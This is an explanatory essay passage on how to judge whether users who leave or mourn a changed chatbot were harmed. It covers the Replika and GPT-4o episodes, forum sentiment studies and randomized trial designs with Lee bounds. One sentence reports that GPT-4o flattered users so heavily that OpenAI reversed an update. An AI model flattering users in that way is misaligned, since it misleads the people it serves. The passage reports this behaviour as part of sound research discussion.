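The 298 people are about one in 345 of those whose usage the researchers sorted, and they are unlikely to be representative. Someone who abandoned Ash in the first week was surely less likely to answer a questionnaire in the third, so the sample probably contained far fewer than 156 Early Dropouts. Even with 50 people in a group, researchers could estimate its average change only to within about 0.3 standard deviations either way, and with five people, to within 0.9 at best. The questionnaires can show that the people who kept answering felt better after three weeks than before, but they can't reliably rank the five patterns, and they provide the weakest evidence about the people who left. Analysts can calculate limits on how the missing users might have fared, but with more than 99 percent missing, the limits would be too wide to help.

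The larger group doesn't solve this problem. A model has less information when someone said little and left, and its estimate can't replace asking that person. Neither group was compared with people who didn't use Ash. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some would have felt better three weeks later whatever they did.

Even if the gradient is accurate, it doesn't show that leaving early usually meant the support had failed. Suppose 24 percent of Early Dropouts, about 12,900 people, improved as much as the average Power User and the rest didn't change. The group's average improvement would be 0.13, the same as the model's estimate, and the people who improved would number nearly eight times as many as all the Power Users. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an average of 0.13 is as compatible with it as with a tiny benefit for everyone.

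In a smaller study, Ash users' average improvement lasted even though their use fell sharply. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, studied 299 Americans with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Participants averaged 3.2 sessions a week for the first six weeks and about 0.5 a week after that, and only 35 percent used Ash at all in the second half of the year. Average depression was 0.93 standard deviations below its starting level at ten weeks and 0.98 below it at twelve months. By week six, a third of those who reported on their goals had fully achieved them. Retention data alone would have shown the steep decline in use but not these improvements.

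These people may have stopped because they had what they needed, but some had probably given up. Hull and colleagues classed 57 percent of participants as non-responders, and the averages at twelve months don't separate people who had stopped from those who still used Ash. The study had no control group and included only people who had answered at least one follow-up questionnaire. Employees of Ash's maker helped write all three studies.

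### How much use is enough?

If people can benefit and then leave, a company needs a better target than maximum use. *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change*, a set of recommendations from an international workshop, calls for researchers to establish *effective engagement*, meaning enough engagement to achieve the intended outcome. One intense period may be enough for some people to start a new habit, while others need brief prompts over a long time. *Beyond Usage Time* argues that once symptoms have improved meaningfully, further use tends to add little and stopping can be clinically reasonable.

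Effective engagement also shows how both views of therapy could be right. Suppose that n sessions bring a total benefit of 10 × ln(1 + n), which flattens as the dose-effect view says, and that each session means giving up W, the outside option in the two-selves model. When W is 1, the best number of sessions is nine, because a tenth would add only 0.95. When W is 2, the best number is four, because a fifth would add only 1.8. The person who stops after four gets less total benefit than the one who stops after nine (16 against 23), but hasn't left too soon, because staying for nine would have cut their net benefit from 8 to 5.

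Effective engagement is fairly easy to judge when a student uses a chatbot to prepare for one exam, because the goal is clear and has a date. Success would look like heavy use until the exam and none afterward. The 18-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study who lost interest in his companion once his exams were over may have been such a case. A company that measured whether users returned a month after the exam would record a failure whatever the student's grade. If the student had stopped three weeks before the exam, the company would have reason to ask whether she had mastered the material, found a better tutor or given up.

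Grief has no set end date. Someone whose husband has died may talk to a chatbot every night for two months and then stop, and no score shows when she has had enough support. She may have started talking to her sister instead, or the conversations may have kept bringing the pain back. One of the teenagers in O'Keeffe and colleagues' study stopped therapy partly because each appointment reminded him that he had something to feel bad about. If she returned on the anniversary of the death, that wouldn't show that the earlier support had failed either. It would be better to look outside the chat, at whether she is sleeping, eating and seeing people, but even that wouldn't show how much the chatbot contributed to her recovery.

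Someone with recurring depression may feel well enough to stop before they have had enough support. *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* puts the best length of therapy for depression at around 12 to 24 sessions, by which point about 96 percent of the people who respond have done so at least once. But responding once doesn't show that a person whose depression comes back has had enough support. For that person, effective engagement might mean using a chatbot for six weeks, stopping for eight months and returning quickly when the early signs reappear. A company would probably count them as lost during those eight months. If it made the chatbot worse in that time, they would be worse off when they came back, but they wouldn't appear among the users who left because of the update, since they were already inactive when it happened.

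Depression can also make people stop. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* notes that users may drop off because they feel especially good or bad. The study found that people who used Ash on more days had slightly better functioning after four weeks. Ten more days of use went with about a quarter of a point more life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale. The number of messages people sent didn't predict how well they were functioning. But all 1,284 people in the study had answered the second questionnaire, so this pattern can't show whether those who disappeared had felt good or bad.

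### Where the comparison with therapy breaks down

Therapists and clients usually agree on a goal, and often on when to stop. *Termination of psychotherapy*, a systematic review, cites a study of private practice in which 67 percent of therapies ended by mutual agreement. A general chatbot has no such arrangement with its users. Someone might open ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet, mention that she isn't sleeping and end up discussing her marriage. She hasn't set a goal or filled in a questionnaire, and nobody will tell her that she is well enough to manage without it.

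Most of her use has nothing to do with support, either. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that mental health was the subject of 5.7 percent of conversations among people with more symptoms of depression and 3.1 percent among people with fewer. If someone in the first group no longer needed those conversations, her use would fall by about six percent and she would still count as retained. A failure of support could be just as hard to see, because the company would record the same fall if she stopped those conversations because they no longer helped but kept using the chatbot for other tasks.

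Therapy takes time and often money, so clients have a reason to stop once they feel well enough. A chatbot is already on the phone and may be free, so users who have recovered can easily keep using it. Continued use is therefore weaker evidence of need than staying in therapy is. Leaving may also be a sign of recovery less often, since people who feel fine have little reason to quit. A score that treated every departure as a failure would still penalize the company when users do recover and leave.

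The most serious difference is who decides when the support ends. The good-enough-level view applies to people who choose when to stop, whereas an update can push people out before they would have chosen to go. Suppose 100 users leave a chatbot in an ordinary week and 160 leave in the week of an update. Some of the usual 100 will have got what they came for. The other 60 would have carried on if the company had changed nothing. They may have been caught in a habit that the update broke, or halfway through something that was helping them, but the research on satisfied leavers gives no reason to assume that they are well.

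## What do grief and anger show when a chatbot is changed?

Some people who quit because of an update post publicly that they are heartbroken or furious. They describe what they feel they have lost, which a usage log can't record. Researchers can collect thousands of these posts within days. Most of their work on them concerns two episodes, one involving a companion app and the other a general assistant.

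### Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

At the start of 2023, about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and subscribers could have erotic role-play with it. On February 3, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes users who wrote of sexual rejection and heartbreak, and forum moderators who posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

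GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed it for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes a later grievance, that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI confirmed this in September. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

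When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it wrote that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That may be a good reason to stop maintaining a model, but it is a poor guide to how much those users lost. Among 100 million daily ChatGPT users, 0.1 percent is 100,000 people. A daily figure also undercounts occasional users, since someone who turned to GPT-4o on one bad night a week would be counted only one day in seven. If the total included free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among people who could was higher. For example, if one user in 20 was paying, it was 2 percent.

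The people who still chose GPT-4o were also unlikely to be typical users. They had kept choosing it over a newer default for five months, and most people with only a mild preference for it had probably switched by then. As a model's share of users shrinks, those who remain are likely to be more attached to it on average. Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around the February retirement, when hardly anyone was using the model, rather than in August, when most users had just lost it.

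### What people wrote

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which De Freitas and other colleagues compared the two episodes. They used software to classify 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent of those about Replika and 15 percent of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Because these last two percentages cover only posts about loss, they don't show what share of users, or even of people posting, were in trouble.

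The 2024 paper by De Freitas and colleagues covers the Replika episode in more detail. The forums received about 93 posts a day before the change, 23 of them negative, and 374 a day afterward, 141 of them negative. The negative share rose from 25 to 38 percent. That is about half the rise in the later study, although the two studies covered nearly the same weeks. The negative share before the change evidently depends a good deal on how researchers select and classify the posts.

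Posting also increased fourfold, so the negative share could have risen this much because upset people came to the forum, even if no regular poster became unhappier. If the original 93 daily posts had kept the same mix, 42 percent negativity among the extra 281 would have produced the new overall share. The new posters' distress would be real, but the change in percentage wouldn't measure how much the average user's mood had fallen.

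Software also mislabels posts. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labeled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 connected it with losing the companion altogether. Posts labeled joyful increased too, mainly because people were joking, being ironic or sharing ways around the new filter. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and those mentioning mental health rose from 4 to 63. A company that looked only at the share of negative posts would have counted someone who wanted a subscription refund the same as someone who felt suicidal.

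In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27 percent showed attachment to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model as a companion, 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent did both. Well over half the posts fitted none of the study's categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each, so a few prolific people could have shifted these percentages.

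Lai treats the removal of choice as a separate grievance. Claims about users' rights appeared in 28 percent of posts in which users complained of losing the choice of model, against 15 percent of other posts, but the language of grief or betrayal was not significantly more common. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The link with rights is partly due to wording, since complaining of losing a choice is much the same as claiming a right to choose. The lack of a significant link with grief is more informative, because it suggests that resentment at OpenAI's decision wasn't just another way of expressing sadness about GPT-4o.

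Wu's larger collection, of 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, runs to the end of March 2026 and shows a similar mixture. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style and the quality of its replies, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. Most of these posts gave two reasons.

How people express a loss also depends on where and in what language they write. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the change and found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts but 38 percent of the English ones, which contained more jokes and insults. Japanese users may have been more attached, or English speakers may have hidden their attachment behind irony. The posts can't confirm either explanation, so OpenAI could not have relied on these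 percentages to conclude that the change hurt Japanese users about twice as often.

### Had the support got worse?

People who called the new models cold were making a claim about the product, which researchers can test without asking anyone how they feel. For *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations with ten user messages each, such as a lonely retiree's daily chats and a 17-year-old's disclosure of self-harm. They sent the same messages to three OpenAI models, five times per model, and had software score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

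| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. Crisis detection improved, and it improved more where it matters most than the averages show. Early in the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. Advice safety got worse, most clearly in a conversation about panic attacks, where the score fell from 9.7 to 7.6. This scale penalizes a model for giving advice it should leave to a professional. Some users who can't afford a professional might find the same replies more helpful.

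If these scores are right, a user could have ended up with a model that felt less kind but was more likely to detect that she was in danger. But the study doesn't compare GPT-4o with the models that most of its users moved to. GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation, and o4-mini was a reasoning model that few people used for company. According to OpenAI's announcement, most usage had shifted to GPT-5.2.

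The scoring is another weakness. A language model did it, and Keeman and Keeman didn't check its scores against human experts' scores. They cite research showing that an apologetic tone can sway such judges. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which leaves little room to register a difference that users might feel. The paper also discloses that the scoring tool, EmpathyC, is a product of Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded. The findings could still be right, but other researchers need to repeat them with human raters before anyone tells users that they imagined the loss.

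The test also left out much of what people said they missed, because every conversation began with no history and used a stranger's scripted messages. One user in Lai's study, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A replacement could match GPT-4o's empathy toward strangers and still not behave like Rui.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people felt a loss because GPT-4o's replies varied more, and people may remember the occasional insightful ones and forget the rest. This is speculative. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either, though nobody is known to have mourned o4-mini. Keeman and Keeman reply that few people had a chance to become attached to it.

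Any change that people think affects the relationship draws some negative sentiment, even if it is an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of AI companions to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn the original companion. The average was 14 out of 100 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 if it became more capable and could now be in love with hundreds of other users at once. These updates were imagined, and people often predict their feelings badly. Yet complaints do seem to recur at later updates. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users were mourning GPT-5.6 in November 2026 and calling its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior. If users mourn each generation of models when it is replaced, their complaints can't all be evidence that OpenAI keeps making its models worse.

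### Four explanations for an unhappy post

An unhappy post may reflect a lasting loss of help, distress that will pass, anger at having no say, or withdrawal from a harmful attachment. A person can experience several of these at once. They have different implications for welfare, but a sentiment score counts them all as negative.

| What the post records | The user some months later, compared with having kept the old version | Effect of bringing the old version back |
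|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss of help | Worse off | Restores the help |
| Passing distress at the change | About the same | Ends the distress sooner |
| Anger at having no say | About the same, unless control counts in itself | Removes the grievance |
| Withdrawal from a harmful attachment | Better off | Brings relief, and the harm resumes |

Users' gratitude when GPT-4o returned in August 2025 doesn't show which explanation was right, because restoring the old version would please users under every explanation in the table. A company that judged its decision by whether complaints stopped would have the same problem.

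Lasting loss is most plausible where people had built something around the old version. One post in Lai's study came from someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal a huge blow. How long the loss lasts depends on whether the user can rebuild what they had. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, finds that people try to preserve their companions when an update disrupts them, for example by writing instructions for how the companion should behave. Someone who spends a week getting a new model to sound like the old one will send many messages, and so will appear very engaged in the company's log.

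Anger at having no say should subside when people get a choice, even if the chatbot is no better. De Freitas and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 320 companion users to imagine an update. About half imagined that it made their companion cold, and the rest imagined that their companion stayed the same. Among those who imagined a cold companion, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 when they had no way back and 39 when the company let them return to the original. The companion was equally cold in both cases, but the option also let people have the old one back, so the 12-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of having a say. Even with that option, people expected to mourn much more than those whose companion stayed the same.

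Withdrawal from a harmful attachment is the hardest explanation to establish. Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups, according to HIIT, as one would expect if the app were harming some of them. But many of the users interviewed for the same research had turned to a companion during loneliness, bereavement or a breakup, so their distress may have come first. GPT-4o also flattered users, so much after one update in April 2025 that OpenAI reversed the update, and users may miss flattery as much as help. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots made people sadder to stop using them but didn't measurably improve their health, so sadness at losing a chatbot doesn't prove that it was doing them good.

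*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who had been role-playing as a prince protected by a female knight. He uninstalled the app after realizing that the story was taking up more and more of his time and thoughts. "Now I feel empty," he wrote. No company had taken anything from him, and by his own account leaving was the right decision. A sentiment classifier would probably label his post as sad and group it with posts from people who had lost support they needed.

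### Is grief itself a loss of welfare?

If welfare means felt experience, grief lowers it for as long as it hurts, even if the companion was software and outsiders find the attachment foolish. On the desire view, people who on reflection wanted the relationship to continue are also worse off. The attachment mattered to the people who had it. In another survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than their favorite app, car or game character, though less than a pet, whose death most people would accept as a real loss.

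There are also good reasons not to add grief to the total as a separate harm. Grief is a response to a loss, so an analyst who counts both the lost companion and the sadness about it may count some of the same harm twice. People also grieve for things that were bad for them. A woman who leaves a controlling husband may cry for months, but that isn't a reason for her to go back. The father who deleted his knight was in a similar position, if he judged his own life correctly.

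Much of this disagreement is about timing. Suppose two people each lose three points of welfare a week for the four weeks after an update, 12 points in all. One then starts seeing friends again and, for the remaining 48 weeks of the year, is half a point a week better off than she would have been without the update, a gain of 24. The other finds no substitute and is half a point a week worse off over the same period. Over the year, the first gains 12 points and the second loses 36, but their posts in the first month could be identical. The grief counts as a loss in both cases, but the later weeks affect each total more.

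Grief can also be evidence that a company handled a change badly, even when the change was right. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s much needed, but some of the users who lost access described it as "absolute hell". Any pain that a warning or a gradual ending would have spared them is a reason to criticize how the company carried out the ban, but not a reason to restore children's access.

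The two research groups seem to disagree about whether offering a way back is kind. De Freitas and colleagues found that it reduced expected mourning, whereas Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who studied posts in five Reddit communities, found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix their companions. Both could be right, because the company in the experiment offered a definite way back, while many people on Reddit were guessing whether the right prompt would revive a companion that had gone for good. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. Choosing to leave may have helped them, but people who make that choice are probably readier to go.

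### Who didn't post, and did the distress last?

The posts in the 2024 Replika paper came from 3,784 accounts, about one for every 660 of the app's 2.5 million active users, according to the paper's figures. De Freitas acknowledges that people who join a forum about a chatbot are likely to be more attached to it than most, and he expects them to react more strongly than the average person.

Forum data's most important omission is the people who left without posting. Some may have switched to a rival app without much concern. Others may have been relieved to stop, or slightly less lonely without the chatbot, like the participants in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. But the silent group could also include the worst cases, such as someone too depressed to write or someone who had told nobody about their companion. Researchers can't tell from forum data whether the silent leavers were on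 average better or worse off than the people who protested, so they can't correct for the omission by assuming that the overall harm was milder than the posts suggest.

The data also leave out people who stayed and kept quiet, and Wu's leave out those who later deleted or hid their posts, since Wu could collect only posts that were still public. The results depend on where the posts came from, too. Lai's study covers one platform and one language, and more than 90 percent of the posts Naito collected came from X.

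In the broadest study of such changes, Do and colleagues analyzed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 disruptions to AI companions. They compared the 90 days before each disruption with the 14 days after it, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to control for wider changes in mood. At the start of an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 percent and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6 percent. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a 1 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. If 1 in 100 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1 in 100 would afterward.

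The increases were larger when the change took away something users relied on to maintain the relationship. Relative to their starting level, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46 percent higher after these disruptions than after milder ones. Loneliness rose more sharply when companies offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations. These comparisons rest on only 19 events. Do and colleagues generally included a change only if it had caused a documented backlash or cut off access completely, so they would have missed an update that users took calmly.

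Rare outcomes are also hard to count by machine. Do and colleagues used classifiers with a reported accuracy of about 90 percent. Suppose 10 posts in 1,000 expressed suicidal thoughts, and a classifier correctly labeled 90 percent of those posts and 90 percent of the rest. It would flag 9 of the 10 suicidal posts and 99 of the other 990. Posts about a companion's "death" might well raise the number of false alarms. A rise in flagged posts is therefore a good reason to look closely and have help ready, but it doesn't show how many more people were in danger.

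Do and colleagues found some signs of recovery. The odds of a post expressing stress jumped at first, then fell by about 0.4 percent a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate the increase would disappear in about 15 days, one day after their data end, although the margin of error includes no decline at all. Posts expressing anxiety and depression also declined faster after the changes that disrupted relationships most. In the Replika data, by contrast, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, almost to the end of the period the 2024 paper covers.

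Even a clear recovery in a forum's mood might not mean that anyone feels better. If a forum has 100 regular posters, 40 of them miserable, and 20 of the miserable ones give up on the app and stop visiting, the miserable share falls from 40 to 25 percent. Statisticians call this *informative missingness*, meaning that data are missing for reasons connected with the outcome. It makes forum sentiment least reliable in the weeks after an update, when the people an analyst most needs to hear from are leaving.

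A long protest doesn't measure lasting distress either. #keep4o posts declined gradually after the February retirement, but 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, found supporters still campaigning in October. Some were by then asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the trained numbers that would let others run it. The supporters may still have been grieving, but they may also have found friends and a cause in the campaign and been doing well.

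No study appears to have questioned the same users before one of these changes and again several months later. Naito argues that tracking reactions over time was impractical because OpenAI kept altering GPT-5 without saying so, which would have mixed up responses to different versions. That does make it hard to explain why people's feelings changed, but researchers could still have found out whether people who lost GPT-4o in August were sleeping, working and seeing friends in February. Zhang and colleagues had surveyed Character.AI users, so a year later they could reach those who had quit.

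## What study design could tell healthy disengagement from harm?

Researchers who start studying a chatbot update after users protest can't find out how those users were doing beforehand. The company planning the update has an advantage because it decides who gets the new version and can question people before anything changes. It can't observe both W₁ and W₀ for any one person, but it can estimate the average of each.

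### Releasing the change to a random half

Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind a companion app. It invites a sample of users to join a study, asks permission to email them even if they stop using the app, and sends them a well-being questionnaire. It gives a random half of them the new model and keeps the other half on the old one. It sends everyone the same questionnaire again after two weeks, three months and six months, including people who haven't opened the app since the first day. The average score in the old-model group estimates W₀, and the average in the new-model group estimates W₁. Exams, divorces and bad winters affect both groups about equally, so they don't bias the difference.

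Companies already test updates on random shares of their users to see how engagement changes. The unusual parts of this design are the questionnaire and the effort to reach people who leave. Phang and colleagues offered their survey in a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, which suited a study of current users but would have missed anyone who no longer visited.

The analysis should compare everyone assigned to the new model with everyone assigned to the old one, whatever they did afterward. Statisticians call this *intention-to-treat* analysis. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users score 64 out of 100 for well-being and the other 100 score 24, for an average of 60. The new model drives away the 100 unhappy users, each of whom loses 10 points, and has no effect on anyone else. The average for all 1,000 falls to 59. But the 900 who stay average 64, so a company that surveyed only its current users would report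 a gain of four points.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a student well-being app called Flourish, included all participants regardless of how much they used the app. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, and slightly faster among students who had the app. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) analyzed only the 155 of its 183 participants who finished. About 12 of the dropouts came from the chatbot group and 16 from the control group, so leaving them out may have biased the results only slightly. Dropout would probably be less even in a trial of an update that upsets people.

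Comparing people who left the new version with people who left the old one would also be misleading, because only the first group includes people the update drove away, and nobody can tell which ones they are. The company can make a fairer comparison by using data from earlier updates to predict, before the release, which users are likely to leave, and then comparing those users across the two halves.

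Keeping half the sample on the old model for six months costs money, and it would be wrong if the update fixes something dangerous. In that case, the company could release the fix to everyone within a few weeks in random order, which would still allow a short comparison. Publicity can also make the update look less harmful than it is, because people who still have the old model may read that it is about to disappear and start grieving early.

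### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers have several short questionnaires to choose from, and each covers only part of welfare.

| Questionnaire | What it asks | Time window | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | How often the person felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and had an interesting daily life | Last two weeks | Loneliness and relationships |
| PHQ-4 | How often two symptoms of depression and two of anxiety bothered the person | Last two weeks | Suicidal thoughts, and differences among people without symptoms |
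| UCLA loneliness scale | How often the person lacks company, feels left out or has nobody to turn to | None stated | Whether the company is a person or a chatbot |
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied the person is with life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10 | No fixed period | Short spells of distress |

The WHO-5 is probably the best single measure of felt experience. People rate each of its five statements from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), and researchers multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100. According to WHO (2024), a score below 50 suggests poor mental well-being and is a reason for further assessment. Because the statements cover the past two weeks, a questionnaire sent one week after an update would also cover a week of the old version.

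*The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015), a review of 213 articles, concluded that the questionnaire is valid both for detecting possible depression and for measuring outcomes in trials. One of the reviewers, Per Bech, had developed the questionnaire. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a trial with people discharged from psychiatric care, cites a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9, a longer questionnaire related to the PHQ-4. The WHO-5 and the depression questionnaires therefore overlap a good deal, so worsening on both is not quite two separate pieces of evidence.

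*A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction* treats 10 points on the WHO-5 as the smallest clinically relevant change. If users' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations is two points. This average could come from everyone losing a trivial amount, or from one person in five losing the full 10 points and the rest losing nothing.

Scores on the loneliness scale depend partly on whether people count a chatbot as company. Phang and colleagues used the scale's eight-question version, which asks people to rate statements about lacking companionship and having nobody to turn to. Someone who counts an AI companion as company will score as lonelier after losing it, even if she sees as many people as before. The study therefore also needs to ask how many people each participant has met or talked to, as the experiment by Zhao and colleagues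 did.

Life satisfaction is the OECD's primary measure of subjective well-being, and 89 percent of its member countries collect it. Critics question whether answers are comparable between people, since one person's 7 may be another's 5. The OECD reviewed this dispute and concluded that the data are meaningful. Random assignment also helps, because generous and severe scorers should be about equally common in both groups. For studies that follow users up days or weeks after a conversation, Anderson and colleagues suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements instead of one question.

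None of these questionnaires covers whether people are getting what they would want on reflection, and they reveal little about how well people function. A few plain questions would help, such as how much people want to use the product, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking. Others could cover sleep, missed work or classes, and time with friends.

### Daily questions, exit questions and the old version

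Someone who was miserable for ten days after an update may be fine when the three-month questionnaire arrives. Two or three daily questions, for a week before the release and several weeks after it, would show how deep the distress was and how long it lasted. The OECD recently dropped questions about "yesterday" from its core set, partly because any one day may be unusual, so they need large samples. Asking the same people repeatedly reduces this problem. If one person's mood varies from day to day as much as usual mood differs between people, averaging seven days cuts the variance of a score, and therefore the number of people needed, by about 43 percent. The reduction is smaller in practice because a bad mood often lasts several days, and daily questions also lead some participants to drop out.

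People who stop using the app should get a short exit survey asking why they stopped, whether they had tried to cut down before, and where they now take the problems they used to discuss with the chatbot. They might turn to a rival chatbot, a friend, a therapist or nobody. Outside researchers should run the survey, since the teenagers in O'Keeffe and colleagues' study were often reluctant to criticize therapy to their therapist.

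These answers alone can't show what caused what. Leavers who turned to friends may be doing well because they had good friends all along. The first questionnaire should ask everyone whom they would turn to in trouble, so researchers can compare people with similar support across the two halves.

After three months, the company could offer the old model back to a random half of the people who lost it. Researchers would compare everyone who got the offer, whether or not they accepted it, with everyone who didn't. If the offer raises well-being and the gain lasts for months, the old model was probably giving real help. A gain that lasts only a week is much weaker evidence, because returning to a habit also brings relief.

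Refusals are informative too, because people who turn down the old model have experienced both using it and going without it, like the Facebook users who cut back after their break. But the offer should come as a surprise, because a promised return date might keep participants waiting, as hopes of a reversal did for some of the companion users in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study. Researchers could explain in the consent form that participants may get different versions at different times, without giving the schedule.

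### When people don't answer

Even a well-run study will lose people. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 people joined the month-long ChatGPT trial and 981 completed it. If those who feel worst are the most likely to stop answering, the remaining answers will overstate average wellbeing. This error matters most when the update itself changes who answers, because it then affects one group in the study more than the other.

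Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to calculate how bad the error could be. Suppose each half of the study has 1,000 people, and 800 answer in the control group, which kept the old version, but only 700 in the group with the new one. Assume that the update can stop people from answering but can't make anyone answer who otherwise wouldn't. Then 700 of the 800 control answers come from the kind of people who would answer either way. The other 100 come from people whom the update would have silenced. The share to remove from the control group is

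(0.80 − 0.70) / 0.80 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent

The researchers can't tell which 100 answers to remove, so they calculate both extremes and use the results as bounds. Removing the 100 highest well-being scores lowers the control average and makes the update look as good as the data allow. Removing the 100 lowest raises the control average and makes the update look as bad as the data allow.

Suppose both groups average 60 on the WHO-5, so the update appears to have no effect, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Removing the top 12.5 percent of control scores lowers the control average to 55.3, and removing the bottom 12.5 percent raises it to 64.7. The update's true effect could be anything from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.7, even before allowing for chance. That is 0.235 standard deviations either way, more than twice the effect of 0.10 that researchers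 might hope to find in a chatbot study.

The width of the bounds depends more on the difference in response rates between the groups than on the number of missing answers. Lee used the method to test whether Job Corps, an American training program, raised wages, which researchers could observe only for people with jobs. At week 90, wages were missing for 54 percent of the sample, yet the bounds on the wage effect ran only from 4.2 to 4.3 percent. In the chatbot study, if extra reminders raised the response rate in the new-version group from 70 to 77 percent, the bounds would shrink from 4.7 points either way to 1.7.

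Researchers already use these bounds in experiments with AI. In one experiment reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people quit while an AI was arguing against their belief, 3 quit while discussing an unrelated topic with it, and none quit while reading a list of facts. The researchers first assumed that the AI had had no effect on those who quit, then calculated the bounds because that assumption might be wrong. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, had to trim its control group much more, by 23.7 percent for one task and 29.3 percent for another. An apparent loss on the first task remained a loss at both bounds (−7.01 and −3.34). On the second task, the apparent gain was 0.77, but the bounds ranged from a loss of 1.58 to a gain of 1.90.

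The assumption that the update affects answering in only one direction is called *monotonicity*, and Lee describes it as "fundamentally untestable". It is doubtful for chatbots because an update might discourage a depressed user from answering while prompting an angry user who usually ignores surveys to answer. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the true effect is zero but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46, because a few people respond in the opposite direction.

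Lee also describes Zhang and Rubin's method, which doesn't assume monotonicity and applies when the two response rates add up to more than 100 percent, as they do here, at 150 percent. Up to 30 percent of people might answer only with the old version, and up to 20 percent only with the new one, so researchers must trim both groups.

| Assumption | Control answers trimmed | New-version answers trimmed | Possible effect on the WHO-5 |
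|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people resemble those who answered | None | None | 0 |
| The update can only stop people from answering | 12.5% | None | −4.7 to +4.7 |
| The update can affect answering in either direction | 37.5% | 28.6% | −22 to +22 |

The last range is too wide to be useful. A company would do better to prevent the gap by paying both groups equally to answer and trying harder to find people in the group that responds less.

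The first questionnaire can also narrow the bounds. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains how to trim separately within groups of people who were similar at the start. If starting scores account for half the variation in later ones, and the response gap is the same at every starting score, the bounds narrow from 4.7 points either way to about 3.3.

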